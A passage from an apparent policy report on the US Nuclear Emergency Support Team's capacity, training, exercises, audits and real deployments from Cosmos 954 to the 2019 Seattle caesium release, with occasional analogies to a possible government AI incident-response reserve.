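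A more realistic estimate starts with the laboratory staff, who fill seven of the eight places on each team; the eighth goes to a federal employee, who leads it. A region with 25 laboratory staff can form three full teams, with four people left over. This matches the minimum of three teams per region in NNSA's 2018 brochure. Seven regions would have 21 teams, enough to cover ten sites around the clock with one team to spare, if each region also has three federal leaders available and regions lend one another whole teams.

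| Assumption | Teams in the field | Sites covered around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| All 305 members deploy in teams of eight | 38 | 19 |
| Seven regions each deploy three teams | 21 | 10 |
| Seven regions each deploy three teams, with a third team at each site to allow days off | 21 | 7 |
| Half of the 21 regional teams are unavailable | 10 | 5 |

If the Washington team also had 25 laboratory staff, the second row would rise to 24 teams and 12 sites. The last row is only an illustration because NNSA does not publish how many members are on call at a given time. Leave, illness and essential laboratory work would reduce that number.

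A membership of 305 spread over ten sites is about 30 people per site. A government planning a similar part-time AI reserve would need a roster much larger than the team it expected to send.

The 2026 football World Cup shows how quickly demand for RAP's people can rise. It had 11 US host cities, one more than the ten sites in the second row, though not every city held a match every day. According to NNSA's *Regional Update* (2026), the Chicago region supported matches in Dallas, Boston, Newark and Philadelphia, all outside its area. Jessica told Tech Briefs that teams at such events work around the clock, like a fire station, for several weeks.

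The regions have time to arrange cover for planned events, but they would not have it in a large accident. The Federal Emergency Management Agency's *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023) calls the department's nuclear responders "a finite pool". It predicts that NEST will have serious difficulty sustaining operations after a few days to a week of intense work unless other agencies supply similar specialists.

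### How Triage works without sending anyone

Triage began after a false alarm in January 2002. Someone found toy soldiers containing a powder, and early readings suggested it was highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a bomb. Scientists from three national laboratories reviewed the data and concluded that the powder was depleted uranium, which posed little threat.

The service works because radioactive materials give off gamma rays at characteristic energies. A detector counts the rays at each energy to produce a spectrum, which can be used to identify the material. After testing 15 models of portable detector, the Energy Department reported that many common low-resolution models often identified materials incorrectly or incompletely.

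A request normally goes to NNSA's 24-hour watch office. An emergency response officer assesses the situation, alerts the on-call scientist and activates Triage, though RAP teams can also activate it themselves. The people at the scene send the spectrum, a reading of the background radiation and photographs. They also report the type of detector, its distance from the object and any shielding. Two scientists analyse the data separately with different software, then review the results on a conference call. A final written report follows within 24 hours.

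In a worked example from the 2013 slides, a search team finds a suspicious wooden box and records a spectrum for ten minutes without opening it. From the spectrum, the analysts identify caesium-137, a radioactive material used in hospitals and industry. They estimate that the box holds 5 curies of it behind a centimetre of lead. They find no sign of bomb material but warn that the source could endanger people nearby.

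According to the 2009 page, analysis starts within 10 minutes of the data's arrival, but the 2013 slides promise only an acknowledgement in that time. They also mention a call back from an official within 15 minutes. NNSA (2008) described the 10-minute start and the 30-to-60-minute answer as "typical", which is weaker than a guarantee. None of these times includes finding the object or recording the spectrum, which should take at least five minutes.

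Even so, Triage can give an answer before a RAP team has to be ready to leave. It also lets scarce specialists help without traveling, so an analyst at Los Alamos can assist a team in Wyoming and then take a call from Florida. The people at the scene need to know how to take a good reading, but they do not all need to be experts in interpreting it. If the material is harmless, NNSA can avoid sending a larger team.

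The consequence management home team applies the same idea to a wider range of work. In 2008 its five on-call posts were two coordinators for the conference line, an assessment scientist, a mapping specialist and a web administrator. Together they could provide the same products and advice as a full FRMAC, apart from field measurements. PNNL has since helped build NEST.net Green, a controlled cloud network on which responders and outside partners can share documents and data.

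Remote help still depends on someone at the scene sending usable data. Triage accepts files from many kinds of detectors and specifies in advance what else it needs. An AI equivalent would have to agree with companies beforehand on which logs they would send, in what format, and over which secure connection.

### Whether the teams meet these times

NNSA does not appear to publish how often its teams meet these standards. The 2026 order requires the head of NEST's parent office to "develop, maintain, and publish" a system for tracking the programme's performance, but it does not require the office to release the results to the public. FRMAC's January 2026 update lists a no-notice RAP exercise in Chicago in July 2025, which would have been a good test of the readiness times, but does not give the result. NNSA's July update describes more deployments, also without response times.

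The only public information on how quickly the teams can respond is their target times and accounts of individual emergencies. NNSA doesn't expect NEST to return to full readiness until the middle of fiscal year 2027, which is a reason to doubt that every team can meet its targets now.

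## What training, exercises and audits show

Training rules, exercises and audits provide some evidence of how well NEST's people do their work once they arrive. NNSA runs the largest exercises and publishes most of the summaries, so it is usually reporting on its own performance. The few outside reviews are older and more critical.

### How scientists qualify and stay qualified

RAP members already work with radioactive material in their ordinary jobs. In 1994 the programme created a course, RAP Training for Emergency Response (RAPTER), to teach them the extra technical skills they need in the field. According to CBRNE Central, a news site on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, the course combined lectures, exercises in particular skills and exercises for whole teams. When RAP still had nine regions, the course ran four times a year and members used it to renew their certification.

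The Department of Energy's 2026 order requires standard training for NEST members and partner agencies, along with "validated proficiency testing", but it doesn't set a pass mark or an interval between tests. A Universal Task List sets common requirements for field teams, home teams and partners, and a federal council standardises the courses. Common standards are useful because regions lend people to one another, as they did during the World Cup.

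Responders also need to know what a real source looks like on their instruments. Jessica, the RAP scientist whom Tech Briefs interviewed, demonstrated with a small plastic disc containing cobalt-60. When she put it on a detector, a new pattern appeared on her screen, well above the natural background.

Local helpers need much less training. According to GAO's *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2006), NEST's search teams could train up to 16 local responders, such as police officers or firefighters, in basic search techniques in less than an hour.

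The order also requires every departmental facility with radiological materials to invite at least one NEST unit to an exercise every three years. The facility must send the invitation at least six months ahead, but the order does not oblige NEST to accept. After an exercise or a real response, each laboratory must help write up the lessons so that federal managers can use them in later training.

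### Mirage Gold

In October 1994 more than 800 people from NEST, the FBI, the Defense Department and other agencies gathered in New Orleans for an exercise called Mirage Gold. In the scenario, a terrorist group called the Patriots of National Unity had hidden nuclear devices in the city, and the participants had to find and disable them. According to Time's *Nuclear Ninjas*, hundreds of scientists walked through the French Quarter with radiation detectors in their briefcases, while rental vans full of electronics drove the streets. The searchers found a mock weapon after three days.

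The players also raided pretend safe houses, questioned informants and studied captured documents. Tilden and Boyd write that intelligence from one raid led a mobile NEST unit to a device in a shed at an airstrip. Scientists and military bomb technicians enclosed it in a foam-filled cone to catch radioactive debris before they disabled it. They then used FBI information to find and disarm a second device on a boat on a nearby lake.

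*The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996* (Richelson, 2009) describes the exercise's after-action report as positive. But Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official directly responsible for NEST, wrote in a January 1995 memo that the organisers had tried to "stack the deck" and achieve "unrealistic success". They had put NEST's people and equipment in position beforehand, and had leaked information about the fake bomb, including its location and the type of radioactive source.

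Even with this help, the players failed to recognise drawings of one bomb's firing system that they found in a safe house. The drawings could have been critical to disabling the device. The organisers had also left out state and local police, who would have to take part in any real search of an American city.

The harshest criticism came from inside the department. Beers, who could have accepted the exercise's flattering result, questioned its credibility and that of NEST's leaders, and asked for a full review. A team led by Duane Sewell, a former Livermore official, delivered its report that July, covering the command arrangements, readiness to deploy, training and field exercises, among other subjects. Tilden and Boyd say that the reforms that followed improved coordination between agencies in written policy and joint exercises.

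By 1996, NEST could send up to 600 people and more than 150 tons of equipment to an incident, but according to the documents that Richelson collected, it had never sent more than 45 people. Officials therefore had to rely on exercises to judge whether a full deployment would work.

The department also began to hold smaller exercises. SourceWatch's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team* quotes Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, then a department official, as saying that NEST and its partners were conducting more focused terrorism exercises more often than in the past. Large exercises continued, and in September 2001 NEST members travelled to a British air base for Jackal Cave, in which special forces were to seize a mock nuclear device for NEST to disable. Richelson's *U.S. Nuclear Detection and Counterterrorism, 1998-2009* (2009) reports that the exercise involved more than 500 people and 62 aircraft.

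The attacks of 11 September ended Jackal Cave early, and all the NEST members there returned to the United States. The evaluators still found practical lessons, including that team leaders needed secure mobile phones that worked abroad. The timing also showed a drawback of large exercises, because some of the people the country would want in a nuclear emergency were across the Atlantic for several days.

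### Cobalt Magnet 2025

NEST's main consequence management exercises are now called Cobalt Magnet, and NNSA holds one every two or three years. The 2022 exercise, in Austin, Texas, rehearsed an attack with a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. NNSS's *Exercise Updates* (2025) describes the series as the only one the organisers fully guide, and so the only one they can rely on to prepare NEST responders for this kind of emergency.

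The latest exercise took place from 14 to 21 March 2025 and simulated an accident at a fictional nuclear power plant in southeast Michigan. More than 3,000 people took part. NNSS's *Exercise Update* (2026) reports over 100 response organisations and calls it the largest and most complex US exercise of its type. An earlier NNSA article (2025) reported more than 70 agencies. Michigan was the lead state partner, and Indiana, Ohio and Canada also took part.

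In the scenario, the plant declared an emergency on a Friday. The first radiation escaped the following Monday, and a second release drifted across Lake Erie into Ontario on Tuesday. Because responders had a weekend to prepare, the exercise was a weak test of how quickly they could deploy, but it could show how well they measured contamination and advised officials.

The organisers made some of the work harder. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Cobalt Magnet Briefing* shows that they planned to keep logistics details out of the players' manuals. They also arranged for simulated journalists. Laboratories received "spiked" samples, to which the organisers had added radioactive material. These are a good test because the organisers know what the laboratories should find. Under the plan, the analysis would continue after the main exercise, and the results would be used in a workshop on recovery.

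Participants submitted more than 1,800 observations, and the evaluators held over 40 follow-up calls. The resulting summary lists 31 areas for improvement and 28 best practices. Most of the areas for improvement were in assessing the situation (ten) and coordination between organisations (nine). Coordination also had the most best practices. These counts do not measure how serious each problem was, and nobody graded the players, so the counts cannot be used to judge whether NEST passed.

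NNSS's early observations included a need for clearer procedures when radiation crosses a state or national border. The exercise also showed no clear boundary between the passing of a radioactive cloud and the contamination it leaves on the ground, which planners tend to treat as separate phases. The 2026 summary adds that organisations needed common ways to check data and to explain technical results to officials without scientific training.

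Some of these lessons have led to changes in Michigan. In *Exercise Excellence*, an article from the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (ASTHO), one participant says that a year later the state was updating its plan for nuclear and radiological emergencies and setting up a group to work on response and recovery after the cloud has passed.

NEST's own mistakes are harder to identify because the public summary covers problems that affected several agencies, while the evaluators sent findings about a single agency to that agency's internal review. This privacy probably encouraged people to be candid. An AI company would want the same privacy after a joint exercise, but then outsiders could not check whether the company had fixed its faults.

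Smaller drills give regional teams more frequent practice. In July and August 2025, RAP and consequence management staff joined New Mexico agencies in Albuquerque for Fiery Yucca, which simulated a train hitting a truck that carried a very large caesium-137 source. Participants tested the full notification process and rescued a mock driver from a simulated radiation field of more than 200 roentgens an hour, enough to give a dangerous dose within an hour or two. Hospitals practised treating contaminated patients and reassuring people who were worried but unharmed. The team also advised on when to reopen roads and what to do about nearby cattle.

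### Public events as regular practice

NEST also gets practice by protecting large public events. Tilden and Boyd put the number of such operations at about a dozen a year, including events such as the Super Bowl and presidential inaugurations. GAO reported that the department's teams carried out about 30 search missions in fiscal year 2005. Most were at public events, but some followed intelligence about a possible threat.

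Jessica told Tech Briefs that planning for the largest events takes several years. A small group may visit months ahead to measure the normal background radiation, walking through the empty stadium with detectors in backpacks and driving around the neighbourhood. Hospitals often set the detectors off because they use radioactive material in scans and cancer treatment. Once the team has identified a hospital's signal, it can spend less time on the same reading during the event. Helicopters may also survey the city from about 150 feet.

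NNSA's *NEST* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the teams covering the World Cup were often supporting other large events at the same time. In Washington they worked at the Salute to America 250 celebration, the Freedom 250 Grand Prix and UFC Freedom 250, a set of martial arts bouts near the White House. Wendin Smith, who heads the office that oversees NEST, said calling the year demanding was "an understatement".

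Event duty gives responders repeated practice with their instruments. They learn to tell a medical isotope from a threat, work alongside the FBI and Secret Service, and staff a round-the-clock operation. Energy Department officials told GAO that regular radiation survey flights helped keep pilots, detection specialists and the technicians who analyse the data proficient.

Local officers can benefit too. In 2005 the New York City Police Department paid about $800,000, from federal grants, for a helicopter survey of the city. It found more than 80 sites with unexplained radiation. Police officers visited them with the department's scientists and technicians, and gained experience with real sources. Most of the sites were medical, but one was a park on former industrial land, where radium had contaminated the soil and created a public health hazard.

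But event duty lacks much of what makes an emergency difficult. The teams know the place and date in advance, and they have usually mapped the background radiation. Tilden and Boyd describe searching a confined area as relatively straightforward and searching a large, undefined area for a weapon as far harder. An event that passes without incident also gives nobody practice at diagnosing a bomb or advising a governor on evacuation, so the consequence management teams need separate exercises.

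NNSA's article says that NEST met the summer's demands, but it gives no figures for alarms, response times or unfilled shifts, and it doesn't report whether the regions could have handled a serious accident at the same time. The summer is good evidence that NEST can sustain planned work for several weeks, but much weaker evidence that it had spare staff.

AI specialists would need a comparable routine between emergencies. Testing new models before release could provide one, because it would bring government experts into regular contact with companies' staff and systems. But like event duty, it would give the experts little practice at responding to an incident already under way.

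### What outside reviewers found

The most detailed public criticism of RAP's performance is twenty years old. The Department of Energy's *Independent Oversight Inspection, DOE RAP Regions* (2006) describes how the department's own inspectors tested the programme between November 2005 and January 2006. GAO summarised two of the inspectors' main findings.

The first was that, in performance tests, RAP teams could not quickly tell state and local governments how to reduce people's exposure or whether to evacuate contaminated areas. Officials would need those answers within the first few hours. A White House assessment of the emergency programme credited the move to regional RAP teams with shorter response times, but the inspectors' finding suggests that arriving sooner had not solved the problem of advising officials quickly.

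The inspectors also found that teams disagreed about how much risk to accept. In search tests with a high risk from explosives, some refused to continue until the risk was completely gone, while others went ahead once the scene met certain safety criteria. Team leaders had to decide on the spot because the department had given them too little guidance. Under the 2026 order, the NEST Director is responsible for accepting such risks, but a team facing a suspicious package would still need rules it could apply immediately.

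GAO's investigation focused on the Remote Sensing Laboratories at two Air Force bases, Nellis in Nevada and Andrews in Maryland. The department protected them at its lowest level of physical security because it believed it had spread their capabilities around the country. But GAO found that the most highly trained teams and all the specialised aircraft were still at these two laboratories. The department had also not decided which RAP team would coordinate contamination measurements if the Nellis team could not.

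The department had never rehearsed such a loss. Officials told GAO that every training scenario included the Nellis teams and the aircraft from the two laboratories. GAO concluded that the department did not know whether it could do the job without them. Exercise planners can easily make this mistake because they naturally want the best people to take part. AI exercises would have the same flaw if planners always assumed that the affected company's senior engineers were available and willing to help.

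Department officials told GAO that exercises had also shown that two simultaneous nuclear or radiological events strained all of their ability to manage the consequences. RAP might now be able to put small teams at ten sites, but the shortage of aircraft and specialists to support them would remain. GAO warned that if the Nellis aircraft were lost, the department could help only one city at a time, because policy generally kept some of the Andrews aircraft near Washington.

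NNSA's reply was mild except on security, where it "categorically" rejected the claim that the two laboratories might not have enough protection. It pointed out that two senior managers had reviewed the arrangements and that both sites were on military bases. GAO was unconvinced because its staff had entered the bases several times with little or no scrutiny of their identification, and nobody had searched their vehicles.

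GAO had also recommended that the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security study whether to conduct more radiation surveys of cities. NNSA agreed that surveys might be useful but said its other work might leave too little time for them. It added that aircraft were unlikely to find a weak or heavily shielded source even with an earlier survey for comparison. The Department of Energy neither accepted nor rejected GAO's recommendations, and NNSA did not discuss the RAP teams' test results in its letter.

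The Department of Energy's *CAMP 4th Quarter FY 2006* describes a corrective action programme that required managers to track and resolve the inspectors' emergency management findings, then judge whether the fixes had worked. The RAP findings should have fallen under this programme. The 2026 order has only a looser duty to track lessons, which makes it harder to tell whether a fault has been fixed.

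The department's inspector general has criticised other parts of the system. According to Richelson, a June 2003 report found shortfalls in the aircraft available to the Joint Technical Operations Team, which helps to disable nuclear devices. Safety+Health's *Emergency preparedness problems still exist at DOE sites* describes another review, which found that sites had not finished all the required emergency planning and did not always share lessons. That review covered the department's sites rather than NEST, but NEST depends on many of the same managers to maintain equipment and release staff.

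Staff cuts could weaken the teams in ways that older audits did not test. NNSA dismissed and furloughed employees in 2025, and RAP is vulnerable to such losses because every team needs a federal leader. A region that lost its few qualified leaders would have to borrow one before it could send a team, even if its laboratory scientists were ready. The 2026 order's exemption from work stoppages should limit the effect of another furlough, but it does not protect anyone from dismissal.

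### What players know in advance

Nearly everyone in a large exercise knows about it beforehand, so they can rearrange their work, check their equipment and read the plan. An exercise with six months' notice therefore cannot establish whether a RAP team would be ready within four hours on an ordinary night. A no-notice exercise can establish this if the organisers record the times and do not warn participants.

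Familiar surroundings can also make an exercise too easy. In one early NEST exercise, part of the Nevada Test Site stood in for a small foreign country. The official commanding the response ran the site in real life, so he knew exactly what help he could find there. Responders sent abroad would have to deal with strangers and rely on local support they had never tested.

An exercise can fairly test players' technical skills even if they know the bomb is fake, as long as they do not know how it works. Tilden and Boyd describe "blind challenges", in which NEST, FBI and military specialists, often with foreign counterparts, try to defeat a mock device full of unfamiliar traps. A spiked sample can test a laboratory in a similar way, provided the laboratory does not know what was added. The leaks in Mirage Gold damaged the exercise more than ordinary advance notice would have because they gave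 away part of the answer.

Failures in exercises are more informative than successes. If a well-prepared team misses an important drawing or takes too long to advise on evacuation, it would probably do no better when tired and frightened. A success may only mean that the organisers set an easy problem. Judgement under real danger is the hardest thing to test, because a player who sends a team towards an imaginary explosive cannot get anyone killed. Even so, some RAP leaders refused to send their teams.

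## What happened when the teams were sent

One of NEST's first large deployments began on 24 January 1978, when a Soviet spy satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. Since then the teams have gone to two major reactor accidents, a botched attempt to remove radioactive material from a building in Seattle, and many smaller incidents. They have also responded to threats and alarms in which, as far as the public knows, nobody had a nuclear bomb. Real emergencies are better evidence than exercises because no organiser can make the problem easier, but most published accounts of them come from people who took part.

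### A satellite in northern Canada, 1978

The teams had time to prepare for the satellite, Cosmos 954. According to NNSS (2023), military trackers noticed its orbit slipping soon after its launch in September 1977. The National Security Council put the Energy Department in charge of any response inside the United States. NEST members in Las Vegas, Albuquerque, Washington and Fairfield, California, were ready to leave at two hours' notice.

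When the satellite came down in Canada instead, President Carter offered help, and Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau accepted. The first Americans arrived the same day and reported to the Canadian Forces. Four days later NEST members were in Yellowknife, waiting to go out to the debris. The Americans had such a long warning that their quick arrival is weak evidence of how fast NEST could respond to a surprise.

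According to Tilden and Boyd, the laboratories' computer models of satellite re-entry, combined with weather data, helped narrow the search area. The debris had still fallen along a track 500 miles long, and the search eventually covered 15,000 square miles. Aircraft and helicopters surveyed the area for radiation, and ground crews followed with hand-held detectors. They found rods, plates and other objects that gave off between 1 and 200 roentgens an hour, the strongest of which were dangerous to stand beside.

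The accounts differ on how much the searchers recovered. The CIA's *Cosmos 954* (1978) reports at least ten pieces by 8 March. NNSS gives a final figure of about 100 radioactive objects, while Tilden and Boyd write of hundreds of pieces. NNSS also claims that the team recovered more than 90 per cent of the reactor's radioactive material. That is hard to believe, because NNSS writes in the same fact sheet that the core broke up into microscopic particles that nobody could collect.

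Surveys near Great Slave Lake detected the particles as a rise in background radiation. Canadian and American experts concluded that the remaining health hazard was minimal and would decrease over time. This advice was probably as useful as recovering the debris, since nobody could have cleaned thousands of square miles of snow and forest.

The joint operation lasted nine months and was too large to keep secret. NEST's graphic designers helped explain the danger to the public, as they still do in other emergencies.

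### Three Mile Island, 1979

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at 4 am on 28 March 1979. Part of the reactor core melted. According to NNSA, nobody had yet held a full-scale exercise for an accident at a nuclear power plant. A RAP team from Brookhaven flew in by helicopter to help the state health department.

By mid-afternoon, an Energy Department helicopter was circling the plant. The scientists on board knew they had found the radioactive plume when their instrument needles hit the limit. The Brookhaven team collected samples of air, soil, plants and water. Its new air sampler ran off a vehicle battery and could show within seconds whether radioactive iodine posed a danger to health. The team found no significant amount of iodine.

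Late that evening, the department's staff briefed the governor. Tilden and Boyd write that the measurements helped convince state and federal leaders that the risk was low, which persuaded them not to order a general evacuation. Because mass evacuations nearly always cause some deaths, Tilden and Boyd conclude that NEST "demonstrably saved American lives". "Demonstrably" is too strong, since nobody knows what the leaders would have decided without the data. But this is one of the clearest public examples of NEST's measurements reaching a decision-maker on the day of an accident.

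The field teams had more trouble reporting their readings than taking them. Alan Kuehner, a former manager of the Brookhaven region, recalled that radios rarely worked and the teams mostly called in their results from pay phones. Many of the phones were inside businesses that closed for the night, so the teams often could not report their readings. The state radiation office also had no dependable way to warn the teams of a new release or a change in the wind. These gaps mattered because the release had exceeded the range of the plant's own monitors. The accident led the government to set up FRMAC, the joint centre for federal radiation measurements.

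### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the outside power supply to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and a tsunami then flooded its back-up generators. Without power to circulate cooling water, three reactors melted down. NNSA responded with all of its consequence management capabilities, the first time it had used the full set in a large nuclear emergency.

The most useful account of the work is *Overview of DOE/NNSA Consequence Management's (CM) Response to the Fukushima Dai-ichi* (Kraus, 2012), by a Sandia scientist. The department activated its home teams and the atmospheric modellers at Livermore on the day of the earthquake. The consequence management home team, with staff at Sandia, Livermore, Los Alamos and the Remote Sensing Laboratory, worked around the clock from 12 March for about six weeks, then continued with one shift a day.

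The field team left later because the White House did not order it to go until 14 March. According to a department announcement reproduced by the National Law Review, the team arrived on 15 March with 33 experts and more than 17,200 pounds of equipment. Six colleagues were already in Japan. Kraus says the team arrived at Yokota Air Base on 16 March, a difference probably due to time zones. The team made a test flight that day and first surveyed the area near the plant on 17 March.

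The field measurements therefore began six days after the earthquake, and half of that time passed before anyone ordered the team to deploy. Some decisions could not wait for the measurements: on 16 March, a day before the first survey, the US embassy and the US military in Japan authorised the voluntary departure of employees' families.

The 33 people at Yokota included 12 scientists from several disciplines, five of whom had doctorates, according to Argonne National Laboratory. The rest had a mix of technical skills, and a separate liaison officer worked at the embassy in Tokyo. Argonne sent four staff in rotation between early April and mid-May, each for 12 days to about three and a half weeks.

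#### Mapping the contamination

NEST's aircraft could not fly as far as Japan, so the team fitted its detectors to US military aircraft. The aerial team's paper, *Aerial Measuring System in Japan*, describes the difficulty of flying over rough terrain with pilots who were skilled but did not know the required flight patterns. The plant was still releasing radioactive material, so the contamination could change between surveys.

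Aircraft can map a large area quickly, but their readings need checking against measurements on the ground, so the field teams used theirs to calibrate the aerial data. They also took samples to find out which radioactive materials had escaped, how far those materials had moved into the soil and whether they were getting back into the air. By Kraus's count, the teams collected more than 620 air samples and 141 soil samples, and recorded more than 117 gamma-ray spectra.

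Kraus counts more than 85 survey flights and 490 flight hours. *Responding to the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (Aoki, 2026) gives a total of more than 100 flights between 16 March and 28 May. The totals may differ because Kraus stopped counting earlier. The flights showed that the main band of contamination stretched about 80 kilometres north-west of the plant and that the more crowded coastal districts had received much lower doses.

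Several other groups also measured radiation. The US and Japanese governments carried out joint aerial surveys. A 36-member Air Force radiation team arrived on 21 March and completed 52 monitoring missions by 27 May, according to the Department of Defense. The Energy Department later trained and equipped Japanese crews and US forces in Japan to fly its detectors, so the field team could go home while the surveys continued.

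#### How officials used the results

American officials had to decide where troops could safely deliver aid, what to tell US citizens in Japan and whether fallout threatened the United States. The home team's results went to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which checked the calculations and asked for many more. In response to some of the more unusual requests, the scientists estimated how much caesium and strontium would be absorbed by rice, and what dose people might receive from drinking reindeer milk.

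The largest decision was whether to evacuate as many as 80,000 US citizens from around Tokyo and Yokohama. Aoki, then a senior Energy Department official, managed the flow of data in Washington and assigned work to the laboratories. Laboratory scientists modelled how the accident might develop and estimated public exposure in hypothetical worst cases. Aoki calls the results "valuable context" for the political leaders, who never ordered the evacuation.

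Kraus describes another worst-case calculation, in which scientists assumed that one reactor released its entire core, two others released 40 per cent of theirs, and the wind blew steadily towards whichever place they were studying. Kraus calls these assumptions unrealistic, but even under them, no projected dose in Alaska, Hawaii, Midway or the US West Coast exceeded federal guidelines for evacuation or for giving out potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid. The highest projected thyroid dose for a one-year-old was about 4,060 millirem, in northern California. Officials could therefore conclude, without knowing exactly how much radioactive material had escaped, that Americans at home could stay where they were.

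Many people did not get that message. Drugstores in California sold out of potassium iodide, and poison control centres received at least 33 calls about its side effects. Aoki concedes that federal agencies were slow to give state and local governments data on the radiation reaching the United States. Faster sharing might not have prevented the rush, but it would have given local officials information to pass on to the public.

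Japanese officials were reluctant to agree to publication of the measurements from Japan, so the United States published them on its own, with what Aoki describes as tacit Japanese concurrence. The Energy Department put its first data online on 22 March, five days after the first survey.

#### What went wrong

Kraus's slides list several problems. The home team had too few people, and some of them burned out. Japan was 15 hours ahead of New Mexico, which made it harder to coordinate with the field. The command staff were overwhelmed and gave every request top priority. They struggled to keep track of who was doing what at several American laboratories and several places in Japan.

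The pressure for quick answers also affected the science. Kraus writes that quality checks on the home team's assessments "were not always adequate". Some early field samples arrived with poor records, and Sandia's staff had to get what information they could from them while correcting the process. For some time the scientists did not know the mixture of radioactive materials or the current state of the reactors. Meanwhile, different agencies were making their own predictions.

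Getting people released from their ordinary jobs was another problem. Some parts of Sandia were reluctant to offer key staff or resources because their own work would suffer. Kraus credits "Jill" with settling some of these disputes and says merely using her name settled others. This was probably Jill Hruby, a Sandia executive at the time and later head of NNSA. The department's current order requires laboratories to take part in NEST's operations, but the experience at Sandia suggests that the rule will work much better if a senior manager supports it.

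Kraus also complains that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not get fully involved until four or five days into the accident. The commission hesitated to use Sandia's earlier research on this kind of accident because it had not been fully reviewed. That caution was reasonable, though Sandia's scientists had an obvious interest in seeing the research used. A review completed before the accident would have avoided the argument.

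Aoki is much more positive than Kraus and attributes the success of the US aid effort to years of planning and training. Both could be right, since the teams produced a map that officials needed but exhausted their staff to do it, and they probably could not have handled a second accident at the same time.

### The caesium release in Seattle, 2019

In May 2019 a subcontractor was removing a radioactive source containing 2,900 curies of caesium-137 from a University of Washington research building in Seattle. NNSA wanted such sources taken out of use so that nobody could steal them for a weapon. The workers tried to open the source's metal holder with a power saw, but they cut into the source and contaminated themselves, several observers and much of the building.

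NNSA's *Sealed Source Recovery at the University of Washington* (2020) reconstructs the response almost minute by minute:

| Date and time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 May, about 8:15 pm | The saw breaches the source |
| 2 May, 9:29 pm | The workers realise that they may have breached it |
| 2 May, 10:25 pm | A police officer at the site calls 911 |
| 2 May, 11:20 pm | The fire department contacts the department's radiation medicine centre; RAP joins the call |
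| 3 May, 1:10 pm | The university formally asks for a RAP team |
| 3 May, 2:05 pm | NNSA authorises the deployment |
| 3 May, 7:07 pm | The team arrives from Richland, in eastern Washington State |
| 5 May, 2:30 pm | The team leaves |
| 14 May | NNSA's leaders arrive |
| 17 May | The organisations set up a unified command |

The team arrived five hours after NNSA authorised it to go, within the old six-hour standard but almost 20 hours after RAP first heard about the accident. Most of the delay came before the formal request. University staff did not know whom to ask until the state health department suggested RAP. The federal team leader in Richland had chosen seven people and planned the journey overnight without waiting for a request.

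RAP and the medical centre also gave advice by telephone that night while firefighters washed contamination off the workers. The investigators found that this remote support worked as expected.

When the RAP team arrived, it found an open decontamination tent and bags of possibly contaminated belongings, but nobody in overall command. Its surveys allowed officials to shrink the cordon. The surveys also showed that the contamination had spread well beyond the loading dock, to freezers on several floors, and that some ventilation systems were still running. The team confirmed that the material was caesium-137, helped staff enter the building to feed research animals, and recommended continued air monitoring on every floor.

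University leaders came to rely on the team to run the response, but NNSA had authorised it only to assess the immediate health risks and whether people could use the building. NNSA headquarters worried that the university would draw the team into the clean-up. When the clean-up contractor's project manager arrived, largely unaware of conditions in the building, headquarters ordered the team home. The university asked the team, which had been in Seattle for less than two days, to stay.

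The response then stalled. With the main ventilation off, temperatures in the building reached about 100°F, and several freezers holding research samples failed. The contractor was short of staff and spent much of its time escorting researchers. State health officials told NNSA managers at a conference that the accident was minor, while the university was asking the governor's office and state legislators to help it get more federal support. NNSA understood the scale of the accident only when its leaders visited on 14 May. It sent the RAP team back, and the organisations agreed on a joint command structure 15 days after the accident.

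Questions about who was responsible added to the delay. The company that runs Los Alamos had hired the subcontractor on NNSA's behalf. After reading the contract, the laboratory concluded that the subcontractor alone was responsible and decided to monitor the situation. An AI company's lawyers might react similarly if a supplier's system caused an incident.

Staff from NNSA and the Los Alamos contractor carried out the investigation, so they were judging their own organisations, but they still said bluntly that the Department of Energy had no established way to hand over from its first responders to a longer-term response run by others. NNSA has since stopped letting subcontractors do this kind of cutting in the field, according to the department. According to slides published by the National Academies, costs and commitments to date total $36 million, with at least $30 million still to come.

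In Seattle, RAP was technically capable but failed to solve the problem because its assignment was too narrow. It found contamination that others had missed, but nobody on the scene could organise a response around its measurements, so they were of limited use.

### The ordinary calls

Most of NEST's unplanned work is much smaller. Wendin Smith of NNSA told NPR that "on a weekly basis" either an unexpected event required a team or a local responder had a question, WGCU reported in 2024. That would be about 50 calls a year, but Smith did not say how many were only questions, so the figure doesn't show how often a team travels.

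In one recent case, police found a radioactive puddle in a fast-food restaurant's parking lot, and NEST traced it to someone who had urinated there after receiving a medical isotope. NNSA's *Radiological Assistance Program Regional Updates* (2025) reports that a RAP team checked an unlicensed soil-moisture gauge in Hayden, Idaho, for contamination and helped the state move it. In July 2026 another team spent two days helping Colorado survey land and homes around a former mill in Cañon City, according to NNSA.

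Sometimes a team helps by ruling out a hazard. On the evening of 11 September 2001, New York City's health department called in RAP because industrial radioactive sources might have been buried in the rubble of the World Trade Center. The team checked rescue workers, equipment and truckloads of debris around the clock until 17 September. It found no sources, so the city could remove radioactive contamination from its long list of hazards at the site.

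A wildfire in May 2026 led to a similar response. The Sandy Fire burned 2,183 acres in southern California, near the Santa Susana Field Laboratory, where the government once operated nuclear reactors. The fire never reached the site, and a RAP team that monitored the air nearby found "no radiological danger to the public", according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Expert Team Provides Proactive Air Monitoring Near ETEC During Sandy Fire* (2026).

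The department is responsible for cleaning up part of Santa Susana, so it had an interest in that result. In August it was still working on its own analysis of the air data. Inside Climate News' *California Officials Scrambled as Spring Wildfire Neared Former Nuclear Reactor Site* reports residents' complaints that a lack of real-time monitoring during fires leaves them unsure of the risk. The department's accounts do not include the team's size or how quickly it arrived, which makes the case hard to compare with Seattle.

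Small calls like these are the most regular part of NEST's unplanned work. Responders use them to stay in contact with local officials and to practice with real materials. The calls put little strain on the system because a few people can deal with most of them in a day or two.

### Threats and false alarms

NEST's founders were more worried about extortionists and terrorists. Tilden and Boyd give no total for the number of threats NEST has assessed. The cases they describe, together with the false alarm that led to Triage, give some idea of the range:

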